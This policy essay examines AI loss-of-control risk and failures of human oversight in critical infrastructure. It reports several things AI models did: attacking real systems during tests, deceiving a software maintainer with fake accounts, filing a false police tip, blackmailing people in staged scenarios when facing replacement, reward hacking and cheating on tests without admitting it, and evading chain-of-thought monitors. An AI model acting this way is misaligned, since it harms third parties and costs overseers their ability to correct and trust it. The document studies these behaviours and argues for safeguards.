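The amount of human direction varies by scenario. If progress stalls, people supply detailed prompts and review the results. If it slows, they define the tasks and review important decisions. If it continues, they set broad directions and boundaries. If it accelerates, AI systems work towards broad strategic goals and can revise those goals when circumstances change. Hobbs and colleagues leave open what happens if the people in charge dislike the revision. The experts they interviewed called the degree of human involvement a design choice as well as a technical matter.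 That description is reasonable as long as designers can enforce their choice, but a study of control would vary that assumption.

Since the trajectories paper recommends almost no policies, the omission has not yet cost it any.

### What adoption and reskilling do well

AI can put people out of work even while it remains under human control. In the Forum's survey of more than 10,000 executives, 54% expected AI to displace many existing jobs, 24% expected it to create many new ones, and only 12% expected higher wages. These are opinions, but they come from people who make decisions about hiring. A government that prepared only for loss of control would fail workers in all four of the Forum's scenarios.

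The case for adoption is mainly about productivity. Gallagher's *AI adoption plan*, written for the UK government, draws on earlier general-purpose technologies to argue that productivity depends more on how deeply firms integrate a technology than on how many have tried it. The government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* cites evidence from past technologies that adoption is faster, deeper and more effective when workers help to shape it.

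Reskilling is harder to assess because AI can change a job in opposite ways. Barhoumi and colleagues cite the economists Autor and Thompson, who distinguish between automating the expert part of a job and automating the simple part. Satellite navigation took over the expert part of driving a taxi, knowing the streets, so more people could do the job and pay stagnated or fell. Proofreading software takes over simple corrections and leaves the difficult ones, so the remaining workers earn more but there are fewer of them. Someone who retrains as a taxi driver may therefore earn little, and someone who retrains as an editor may struggle to find a job. People who design training programmes need to know which tasks AI is taking over, as well as which occupations it affects.

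The IMF's *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (2026) recommends education and reskilling for economies where demand for new skills is strong. Where supply is strong, it instead recommends helping firms use those skills through innovation and access to credit. More training in economies that already have a strong supply could produce graduates who can't find work.

The Forum's scenarios illustrate how training might matter, but they can't measure how much it would. Supercharged Progress and The Age of Displacement both assume exponential AI progress. In the first, early training helps some countries avoid mass unemployment, while in the second, society breaks down. The Forum chose workforce readiness as one of its two axes, so the scenarios had to differ in this respect.

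Income support helps people whom retraining misses or reaches too late. It becomes harder to fund if AI replaces many workers, because governments collect less tax on wages just as more people need help. Insurance tied to employment also protects fewer of those people. Barhoumi and colleagues therefore treat social spending and taxation as one task. In the Forum's Supercharged Progress scenario, governments experiment with wage insurance, basic income and "AI dividends", though none of these is a measure for companies to take.

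### The same policies when control fails

Suppose a hospital group lets AI agents order medicines, draw up staff rotas and assign beds. The ordering agent then starts cancelling deliveries and ignores instructions to stop.

Some of the standard advice would help. If the group had followed the Forum's advice to begin with its lowest-risk problems, the agent might still be ordering only stationery. Using several suppliers would help unless all their models shared the fault. Training would help if it had kept the pharmacists able to order by telephone and recognise a dangerous shortage, but a course on writing instructions for agents would teach neither skill. Both kinds of training count as upskilling, so the number of people trained is a poor measure of whether a hospital could cope.

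Income support would help people who lost work after a large failure, as it does in any recession, but it would not make the failure less likely or shorter. If AI systems had disrupted banking or government computers, the payments might not arrive.

Many good policies would make no difference to whether AI can be controlled. Retraining a redundant clerk as an electrician helps the clerk but has no effect on the ordering agent. The same is true of job placements for young people, credit for growing firms and teams that mix age groups. Retraining alone also doesn't prevent gradual disempowerment if AI comes to do most of the work.

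A third set of policies would increase the hospital's exposure. Agentic workflows give more systems the authority to act, and the savings usually come from employing fewer of the people who could take over. The Forum's image of one worker overseeing hundreds of digital employees shows how little oversight each system could get. If 300 agents each make 20 decisions a day, an overseer working eight hours without breaks has 4.8 seconds to check each of the 6,000 decisions. The overseer could instead check a sample or have another AI system flag suspicious decisions, but then some decisions would take effect before any person had seen them, and the second system would also need to be trustworthy.

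An adoption target is a poor measure of this exposure, because a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements and a water company that lets an agent run its pumps each count as one adopter. Canada could approach 60% mostly through uses like the bakery's and remain fairly safe. Students' agents likewise pose little danger if they summarise lecture notes, and more if they can spend money or log in to university systems. But if Gallagher is right that productivity comes from deep integration, the uses with the largest economic gains will often give AI the most authority. Governments that move firms from shallow to deep use would then raise both productivity and the damage a failure could do.

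Avoiding AI would not make the hospital safe either, because it would still depend on electricity companies, banks and drug manufacturers that use agents. Careful use also teaches staff and regulators how agents fail while the stakes are low. The Prime Minister of Canada makes a related argument for the whole country, warning that slow adoption could leave critical parts of its AI sector under foreign control. A public supercomputer would let Canadians decide who may use it, but would not by itself ensure that the AI systems running on it follow instructions.

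Before giving an agent more authority, the hospital could require its staff to show in a drill that they can shut the agent down and do the work themselves. This is close to the Forum's advice for The Age of Displacement. It would also be expensive, because the hospital would have to keep pharmacists it could otherwise do without, and their salaries are part of the savings it expected from the agent.

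## The first missing risk: AI systems that act on aims of their own

The hospital's ordering agent might ignore instructions to stop because its software is faulty, or because it is pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. A study that treats AI only as a tool cannot include the second cause, because it attributes all harm to malicious users, careless users or malfunctions. Its remedies are policing, training and repair.

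Those remedies assume that the system will not work against them. Unlike an ordinary machine such as a lift, an agent working towards a goal may try another route when something blocks it, including when the obstacle is a safety rule or a person trying to correct it. It does not need consciousness or ill will to do this. "Aim" here means only that a system keeps working towards a result and changes its methods when one fails.

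Some developers already assess this risk separately. In 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a pilot report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report excluded harm that people cause deliberately, and concluded that the company's models of summer 2025 posed no significant sabotage risk.

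Where no such entry exists, people file the events under something else. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor and does not represent the OECD's views. It describes Claude models entering the systems of three organisations during tests, and classifies this as a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they behaved so differently once there.

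### What the models did

The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of these incidents and a fourth it found later.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model attacked it in four runs, downloaded user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model decided it was inside a copy of the entire internet, broke into other organisations' accounts, and stopped when it realised they were real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and then entered a security company's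 database.

Anthropic restarted the runs partway through and changed the evidence to find out what each model was responding to. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been chance, since it carried on in most of the reruns.

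In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it thought the models' own behaviour was also to blame, because they had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July, during a test in which it deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed but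 calls the incident serious.

The cases Anthropic disclosed on 9 October were milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models running commands on a server, sending sensitive forms on real websites and reaching data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. The company found minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of the cases were what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

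The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been assigned to invent and carry out activities on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote on a Philadelphia police website that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip went to spam and nobody forwarded it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that the instructions had not ruled out submitting forms. A list of risks that treats AI as a tool can cover this case fairly well as careless use, but it has no good category for Mythos 5 continuing an attack despite the evidence.

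### Three degrees of loss of control

Calling both events "loss of control" could exaggerate a false tip or understate a catastrophe. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose three degrees of loss of control to distinguish such events. They reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios and compared them by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun).

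| Degree | Severity | Persistence | Disclosed incidents |
| - | - | - | - |
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, too little to count as a national-level event in American risk planning | Relatively easy to contain | All those described above |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost | None |
| Strict loss of control | Human extinction | Permanent | None |

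The placement in the last column is a judgement, but the published facts clearly support it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's models also reached real systems during safety tests. Nothing disclosed about that case suggests damage on a national scale either.

The degrees rank outcomes, so they give little information about causes. A deviation can come from a vague instruction, a software fault or a model that disregards evidence of harm, and these need different remedies. Stix and colleagues also leave gradual disempowerment out of their scale because its course is too uncertain.

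### From an unintended aim to irreversible harm

An AI system's own aims would cause a serious loss of control only if an unintended aim arose in training, nobody noticed it in time, the system gained access and resources, attempts to correct it failed, and the harm could not be undone. The evidence is much stronger for the early steps than for the late ones.

Training can produce behaviour that nobody wanted. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever the program it writes passes a set of checks. If the model learns to tamper with the checks, it collects the same reward, and training strengthens the habit. Researchers call this reward hacking. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic study in which reward hacking led an experimental model, trained on real coding tasks, to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage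 safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to do any of this.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AISI tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

In the AISI's study of its own incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked models whether the maintainer under attack was a real person and found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file meant for AI coding assistants that the maintainer must be an AI, though human programmers use such files too. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the task to continue, whereas random mistakes would have supported both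 conclusions. The researchers suspect that training that favours completing tasks caused this pattern, but call their evidence indirect. Anthropic searched its own training records and found no single cause.

An AI aim that lasts from one task to the next is still conjecture. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in the incidents it studied. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, the company had also been fairly confident that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, was using unwanted means to do a user's task and had no unrelated hidden goal. In July 2026 Anthropic did publish cases of models acting against a user's instructions on motives of their own, such as protecting another model or steering a human colleague, but these cases were simulated.

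There is also good evidence that developers can miss such behaviour. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. An incident from January 2026 went undiscovered until August.

Monitoring also has weaknesses. Developers often have one AI system read another's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on records of its incidents, they missed Mythos 5's attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. A different monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

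Reading a model's reasoning may become less useful in any case. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor this way than its predecessors. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the AISI had expected. This makes an unnoticed aim more plausible, though a model can be hard to monitor without concealing anything. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents.

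The record on access and resources is mixed. Mythos 5 obtained and used other people's credentials, but each run in Anthropic's incidents ended after 10 to 34 hours, and no model built up a lasting base outside the company. The initial access came from human error. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research expects people to keep supplying access, because companies and governments have economic and strategic reasons to put capable systems in important places and give them broad permissions. Apollo Research calls the result a "state of vulnerability", in which a single trigger could cause a bounded or strict loss of control. The trigger could be a misaligned aim or an ordinary fault in a system without one.

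Correction has worked so far, at least when people corrected the whole operation, as Anthropic and UK AISI did without any model preventing them. Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its work about two months after reporting the incident.

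Correcting a model mid-task was less reliable. A model on a long task works from a written summary of its work so far. Järviniemi and colleagues took Mythos 5's summary from just before the attack on the maintainer and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. With about four added statements, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. With 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 samples. All of this took place in simulation. An operator would also normally put such an order in the instructions, where a model might give it more weight.

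The evidence that models resist replacement comes from staged scenarios. The Jerusalem Post reports that in 2025 Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of simulated office scenarios, most often when it faced replacement or conflicting goals. No published incident shows a system stopping its operators from shutting it down.

Large, irreversible harm is entirely conjecture. Deleted records may be gone for good, but a company survives their loss. The argument for something worse is that the risk accumulates over time. Stix and colleagues think a society in a state of vulnerability is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat indefinitely, because each change in the systems or their uses is another chance for one to arise.

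That depends on whether the yearly risk falls over time. If the chance of a serious event stayed at 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If it began at 1% and halved every year, the chance of ever having one would stay below 2%. Nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth.

### The case for reassurance

Sceptics can first point to how little damage anyone has suffered. A false tip went to spam, and the UK incident caused no real-world harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* stresses that Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a configuration error, not because they decided to break out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* found no case in which a model running in the company's own sandbox, a walled-off test environment, broke out to reach outside resources.

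The settings were also unusual. The models had been told to attack something, they ran without the safeguards of the released products, and exercises of this kind are normally simulations. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence about how far their results apply beyond cybersecurity.

Newer Claude models do much better. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has passed the blackmail evaluation. Anthropic also simulated Mythos 5's first incident and counted how often each model took a severely harmful action. The AISI ran 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

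In November 2026, Anthropic published results from a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The test counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Help Net Security reported the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

| Test | Earlier Claude model | Later Claude models |
| - | - | - |
| Blackmail and similar misconduct in staged offices | Opus 4: up to 96% | No blackmail since Haiku 4.5 |
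| Anthropic's replication of the first Mythos 5 incident | Mythos 5: about 80% | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |
| The AISI's 100 simulated challenges | Mythos 5: 60% | Opus 5: 1%; Mythos 5.1: 0.3%; Opus 5.5: 0% |
| Anthropic's weakened sandbox | Mythos 5: 39% | Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. In November the company rated the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes settings as low. A developer has an interest in giving such ratings, and outside scrutiny was limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report's findings for the evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively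 lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) raise another objection, based on their review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found that the papers often failed to substantiate their bold claims. Many treated AI as a rival with a human-like mind and said little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Bareis and colleagues want attention to move from the worst imaginable outcome to how people are building AI into society now. They ran their literature search in September 2024, so it could not include the incidents of 2026. But those incidents support only the early steps of the path, so the criticism still applies to confident claims about the last steps.

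A path of five steps is also less likely than any one of them. If each step had a one-in-five chance once the previous steps had happened, the chance of the whole path would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But one cause can raise several of these chances together. A system capable enough to hide an aim would probably also be good at gaining access and avoiding correction.

### What awareness of testing does to the numbers

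The falling rates are the sceptics' best evidence, but they are reassuring only if models behave the same way outside tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, when tested, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic also says that the model's real-world behaviour is harder to predict because it often suspects it is being tested.

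Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 of 100 runs and behaves perfectly in all of them. In the other four it suspects nothing and misbehaves in two. The test reports a misbehaviour rate of 2%, but the rate for an unsuspecting model is 50%. In general, if *a* is the share of runs with suspicion, the test measures

*a* × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when not suspicious).

When *a* is close to 1, the second rate hardly affects the result, though it may be the one that matters in everyday use. The example is invented, and the AISI's 96% and Anthropic's 3.1% come from different tests, so they cannot simply be combined. A model may also consider that a situation might be a test without being convinced that it is. The true rates could be the same with and without suspicion, and then the low figure would be accurate.

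Järviniemi and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared models. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. The later Anthropic models attacked far less but raised it much more often, so the researchers could not tell whether those models were better aligned or better at recognising tests.

A model that believes its surroundings are fake can also look worse than it is, because it may attack thinking that nobody can be hurt. GPT-6 Astra delivered malicious code in 32% of the AISI's challenges, up from 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI's models did not share the downward trend. But GPT-6 Astra also stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring than it looks, because that model mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for not attacking.

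Developers could in principle measure how much test awareness changes a model's behaviour, but they publish little about it. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) points out that Anthropic's audits found test awareness shaping a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because a model too often said it suspected it was being tested. It also cites a possible remedy in which researchers alter a model's internal activity to weaken this awareness, then see whether its behaviour changes.

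Even an accurate failure rate doesn't measure how much a model can do. Mythos 5.2's rate in the weakened sandbox was about a thirteenth of Mythos 5's. If companies gave the new model twenty times as many comparable tasks, the number of failures would still rise, and each could do more damage if the model had wider access. In April 2026, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk, in a passage reproduced in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*.

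A foresight team can add the missing entry without settling this dispute. Both sides accept that deviations have happened, but they disagree about how far AI systems will go. The team could describe the risk at the level already observed, as an agent that does harm to finish its task and continues despite evidence or orders to stop. Its signposts for a more serious entry might be an unintended aim that persists across unrelated tasks, a system that keeps its access after its operators revoke it, or frequent misconduct in ordinary use by models that do not suspect a test.

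## The second missing risk: failed oversight in critical infrastructure

An AI system can do serious damage without any aim of its own. Suppose a power company lets an agent choose which lines to switch off for repairs, and an engineer must approve each choice. The agent misreads a sensor and proposes to disconnect the line that supplies a hospital. The engineer has approved several thousand sensible proposals that month and approves this one too. The agent would have left the line connected if the engineer had said no.

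Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot go without for long, such as power grids, payment networks and hospitals. Keeping a person in charge protects the public only if that person notices mistakes, has time to act and still knows how to do the work. Researchers have studied these conditions mostly in medicine and office software, so applying their results to a control room involves some guesswork.

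### What people miss when they check AI

For people who use agents on their own computers, checking the agents' actions already turns into habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that handled users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions were approved automatically, a setting some users switch on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt gave users too little information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises any code the file contains.

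A long run of approvals is therefore poor evidence that an agent deserves more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. If the power company treated its engineer's several thousand approvals as a safety record, it would be counting some that the engineer gave out of boredom.

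Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people with no software background supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action separately let through 96 of 238 such oversteps, or 40%.

Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group let through about 60% of the oversteps. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they then approved most of the oversteps. The setting was artificial because nobody could lose real money, and a trained engineer would know the job better than these participants knew theirs.

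Experts do seem to make fewer such mistakes. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples and then saw advice from an AI system. Across 560 assisted assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement 38 times, or about 7%. Correct advice led them to correct a wrong judgement 29 times. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

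*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. The rate of switching to a wrong AI recommendation was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The experiment measured only how often people followed bad advice, not how often they overlooked a problem because the AI raised no alarm. Such oversights could matter more in a control room.

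The effect also depends on how much people care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, and four without it. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. Studies of experts doing their real work found much weaker evidence or none.

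That is encouraging for hospitals and grids, but work can be arranged so that even careful people stop correcting errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. A company creates the same obstacle if an engineer can approve a proposal with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it.

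### When decisions outrun the reviewers

Even good reviewers can fall behind when their workload grows. Suppose a payments company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and ten of them (0.1%) are harmful. Reviewers catch 90% of the harmful ones, so one gets through. The company then expands to 100,000 actions a day with the same agents and the same staff. Now 100 actions a day are harmful, the hurried reviewers catch only half, and 50 get through.

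With *N* actions, a harmful share *h* and a share *c* of those caught, the number that get through is

*N* × *h* × (1 − *c*).

The agents are as reliable as before, but ten times as many actions produce ten times as many errors, and reviewers miss a share five times as large. To get back to one uncaught error a day, the reviewers would have to catch 99% of errors. If they still caught only half, the agents would have to be 50 times more reliable.

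With 20 reviewers working eight hours each, the time per action falls from 58 seconds to less than six. The company could let them skip actions that are easy to reverse. If only 2,000 of the 100,000 actions were irreversible, the reviewers would have almost five minutes for each. But someone would have to sort the actions correctly, and a payment that the company can recall at noon may be irreversible by evening. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in each approval prompt whether the user could undo the action.

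### When nobody can take over

An operator who notices that an agent has failed still has to do its work, perhaps after years of not doing it. The best-known measurement of this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that doctors' adenoma detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely.

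According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, the study covered 19 specialists at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. It compared 795 procedures done without AI before the change with 648 done without AI after it. Because the study was observational, something else that changed over those months could explain part of the drop. The Decoder reports that the study involved only one AI system and that experts want doctors to practise regularly without AI.

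Grid operators could lose skills in the same way, though we can't estimate the size of the loss from a colonoscopy study. The Polish doctors still did some procedures without AI, but an operator whose agent balances the grid every day may get no practice at doing it by hand before the agent fails.

### When many systems fail together

So far the errors have occurred one at a time. They may not do so when many operators use the same model.

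Suppose each of ten hospitals in a city has a 1% chance on any day that its ordering agent fails badly. If the agents run on unrelated models and fail independently, three or more will fail on the same day about once in 24 years. When only one fails, the other hospitals can usually lend medicine to the one affected. If all ten agents share a model and a fault in it disables all of them together, they will all fail on the same day three to four times a year. The average number of failures is 0.1 a day in both cases, so a regulator who looked only at averages would see no difference. Real hospitals would fall somewhere in between, because each has its own data and instructions.

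A shared model also weakens checking. In the payments example, a second check that independently caught 90% of what the first one missed would reduce uncaught errors from one a day to one every ten days. A second check with the same blind spots as the first would catch nothing more. The same can happen when the second checker is a person who has already seen the AI's verdict and tends to trust it.

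The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 offers an analogy, though it involved ordinary software rather than advanced AI. The security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at hospitals, banks and airlines. It withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. Each organisation had chosen a reputable supplier, but because they had all chosen the same one, a single faulty update disrupted them all at once.

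Agents can also trigger reactions in each other without sharing a fault. For example, one bank's agent might hold back unusually large payments to a second bank. When the expected money does not arrive, the second bank's agent delays its own payments, and a third bank's agent does the same. Each agent is following a cautious rule, and each bank's overseer sees a sensible decision but cannot see the whole chain.

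Trading programs, again without advanced AI, did something similar on 6 May 2010. During a large automated sale of contracts tied to American share prices, fast trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another. According to American regulators, these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. Prices fell sharply, then began to recover after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. No person could have intervened that quickly, but people had set the conditions for the pause in advance.

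### Automation also prevents mistakes

Operators can reply, with strong evidence, that people make mistakes too and that automation prevents many of them. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. The AI-supported screening took 44% less reading work and was equally good at clearing healthy women. Sánchez also cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people in the United States every year.

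Human review can make results worse. In another trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. In Yan's experiment, an automated reviewer blocked a larger share of oversteps than the people who wrote their own rules, by 14.5 percentage points. Power companies also rely on equipment that automatically disconnects a faulty line in a fraction of a second, and it would make no sense to delay it for human approval.

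This is a good argument against requiring a person to approve everything, but a weaker one against preparing for failure, because a system that is better on average can still fail badly. Line-protection equipment does one narrow job that engineers can test in advance, whereas an agent that plans repairs may meet situations nobody tested.

Operators also can't assume that they will notice when an AI system performs poorly. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in use when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, and routine use had not revealed the problem. A poor model can miss the same kind of patient at every hospital that uses it, while a tired doctor might miss only one.

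### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act, the broadest law on the subject, allows "high-risk" AI systems on certain conditions, including human oversight. Under the text adopted in 2024, the people overseeing a system must be able to override or stop it, and its design must help them stay alert to automation bias. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company can't avoid high-risk status merely by promising that a person will check the output, since human oversight is a duty that comes with that status.

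These requirements do not yet apply to critical infrastructure. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. It set a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The main reasons legislators gave were delays in technical standards and in appointing national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

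Some systems will be exempt from the rules even after those dates. A supplier that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the rules apply can keep selling the same model without complying until it significantly changes the design. This gives suppliers a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes.

The rules also cover less than the phrase "critical infrastructure" suggests. The relevant category includes electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure. Under the draft guidelines, an AI system in these sectors counts only if it is a safety component and a member state has officially identified its operator as critical. The July regulation's definition of a safety function excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or better performance.

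The draft guidelines, which the European Commission published in May for comment, show where the line might fall for a power grid:

| AI system | High-risk? | Reason in the draft |
| - | - | - |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Warns the control centre of a likely outage | No | An operator decides what to do, other safeguards exist, and a false alarm causes no outage |
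| Forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision | No | No direct link to harm, although a malfunction could affect grid stability and the electricity supply |
| Watches the network only for hackers | No | Cybersecurity is not a safety function |

The reasoning about outage warnings is sound for false alarms but less convincing when the system fails to warn, because operators who depend on the warnings may stop looking for trouble themselves. The draft counts the warning system as only one precaution among several, which holds as long as operators maintain the others. The European Commission says it may update its examples, so the boundary the draft sets could still change.

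This category does not include payments or hospitals, though other rules cover parts of them. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and payment firms to report major computer incidents, test their resilience and assess how far they depend on single suppliers. The act has no specific rules for AI agents. Medical device rules often cover medical AI, but probably not an agent that only orders a hospital's supplies.

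Australia has a different gap. Its critical infrastructure law covers AI infrastructure only if it serves the government or other critical infrastructure, according to The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025).

### How these risks end up under other headings

A foresight study that assumes AI is controllable can still mention oversight failures under other headings. If a hospital's AI agent cancels deliveries and nobody notices, the study can classify this as a skills problem, because trained staff should have noticed, or as a cybersecurity problem, because hackers could cause the same shortage. Both descriptions are partly right. The World Economic Forum's no-regret strategies, for instance, cover skills but not human oversight.

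The heading matters because it suggests the remedy. People naturally respond to a skills problem with training, but Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong AI advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy. That is a reason not to rely on training alone, though one trial doesn't show that training is useless. The table gives the likely result for each kind of failure.

| Failure | Likely heading | Remedy that remains | Measure that drops out |
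| - | - | - | - |
| Approval becomes routine | Skills | Courses on using AI | Limits on what agents may do in named systems |
| Decisions outrun review | Productivity | Faster review tools | Caps on volume; automatic pauses |
| Staff cannot take over | Skills | Retraining for new tasks | Manual fallback; takeover tests |
| Many operators share a model | Cybersecurity | Security checks on the supplier | Diversity of models and suppliers |
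| Agents set each other off | Cybersecurity | Monitoring for intruders | Incident reports shared between operators |

A limit on autonomy could be narrow. A grid company might let an agent schedule repairs on any line except those that supply hospitals. An engineer would have to plan those repairs without seeing the agent's proposal. Yan's results suggest that the company should set such limits itself, because people who can choose "ask" usually do, and then tend to approve what the agent proposes.

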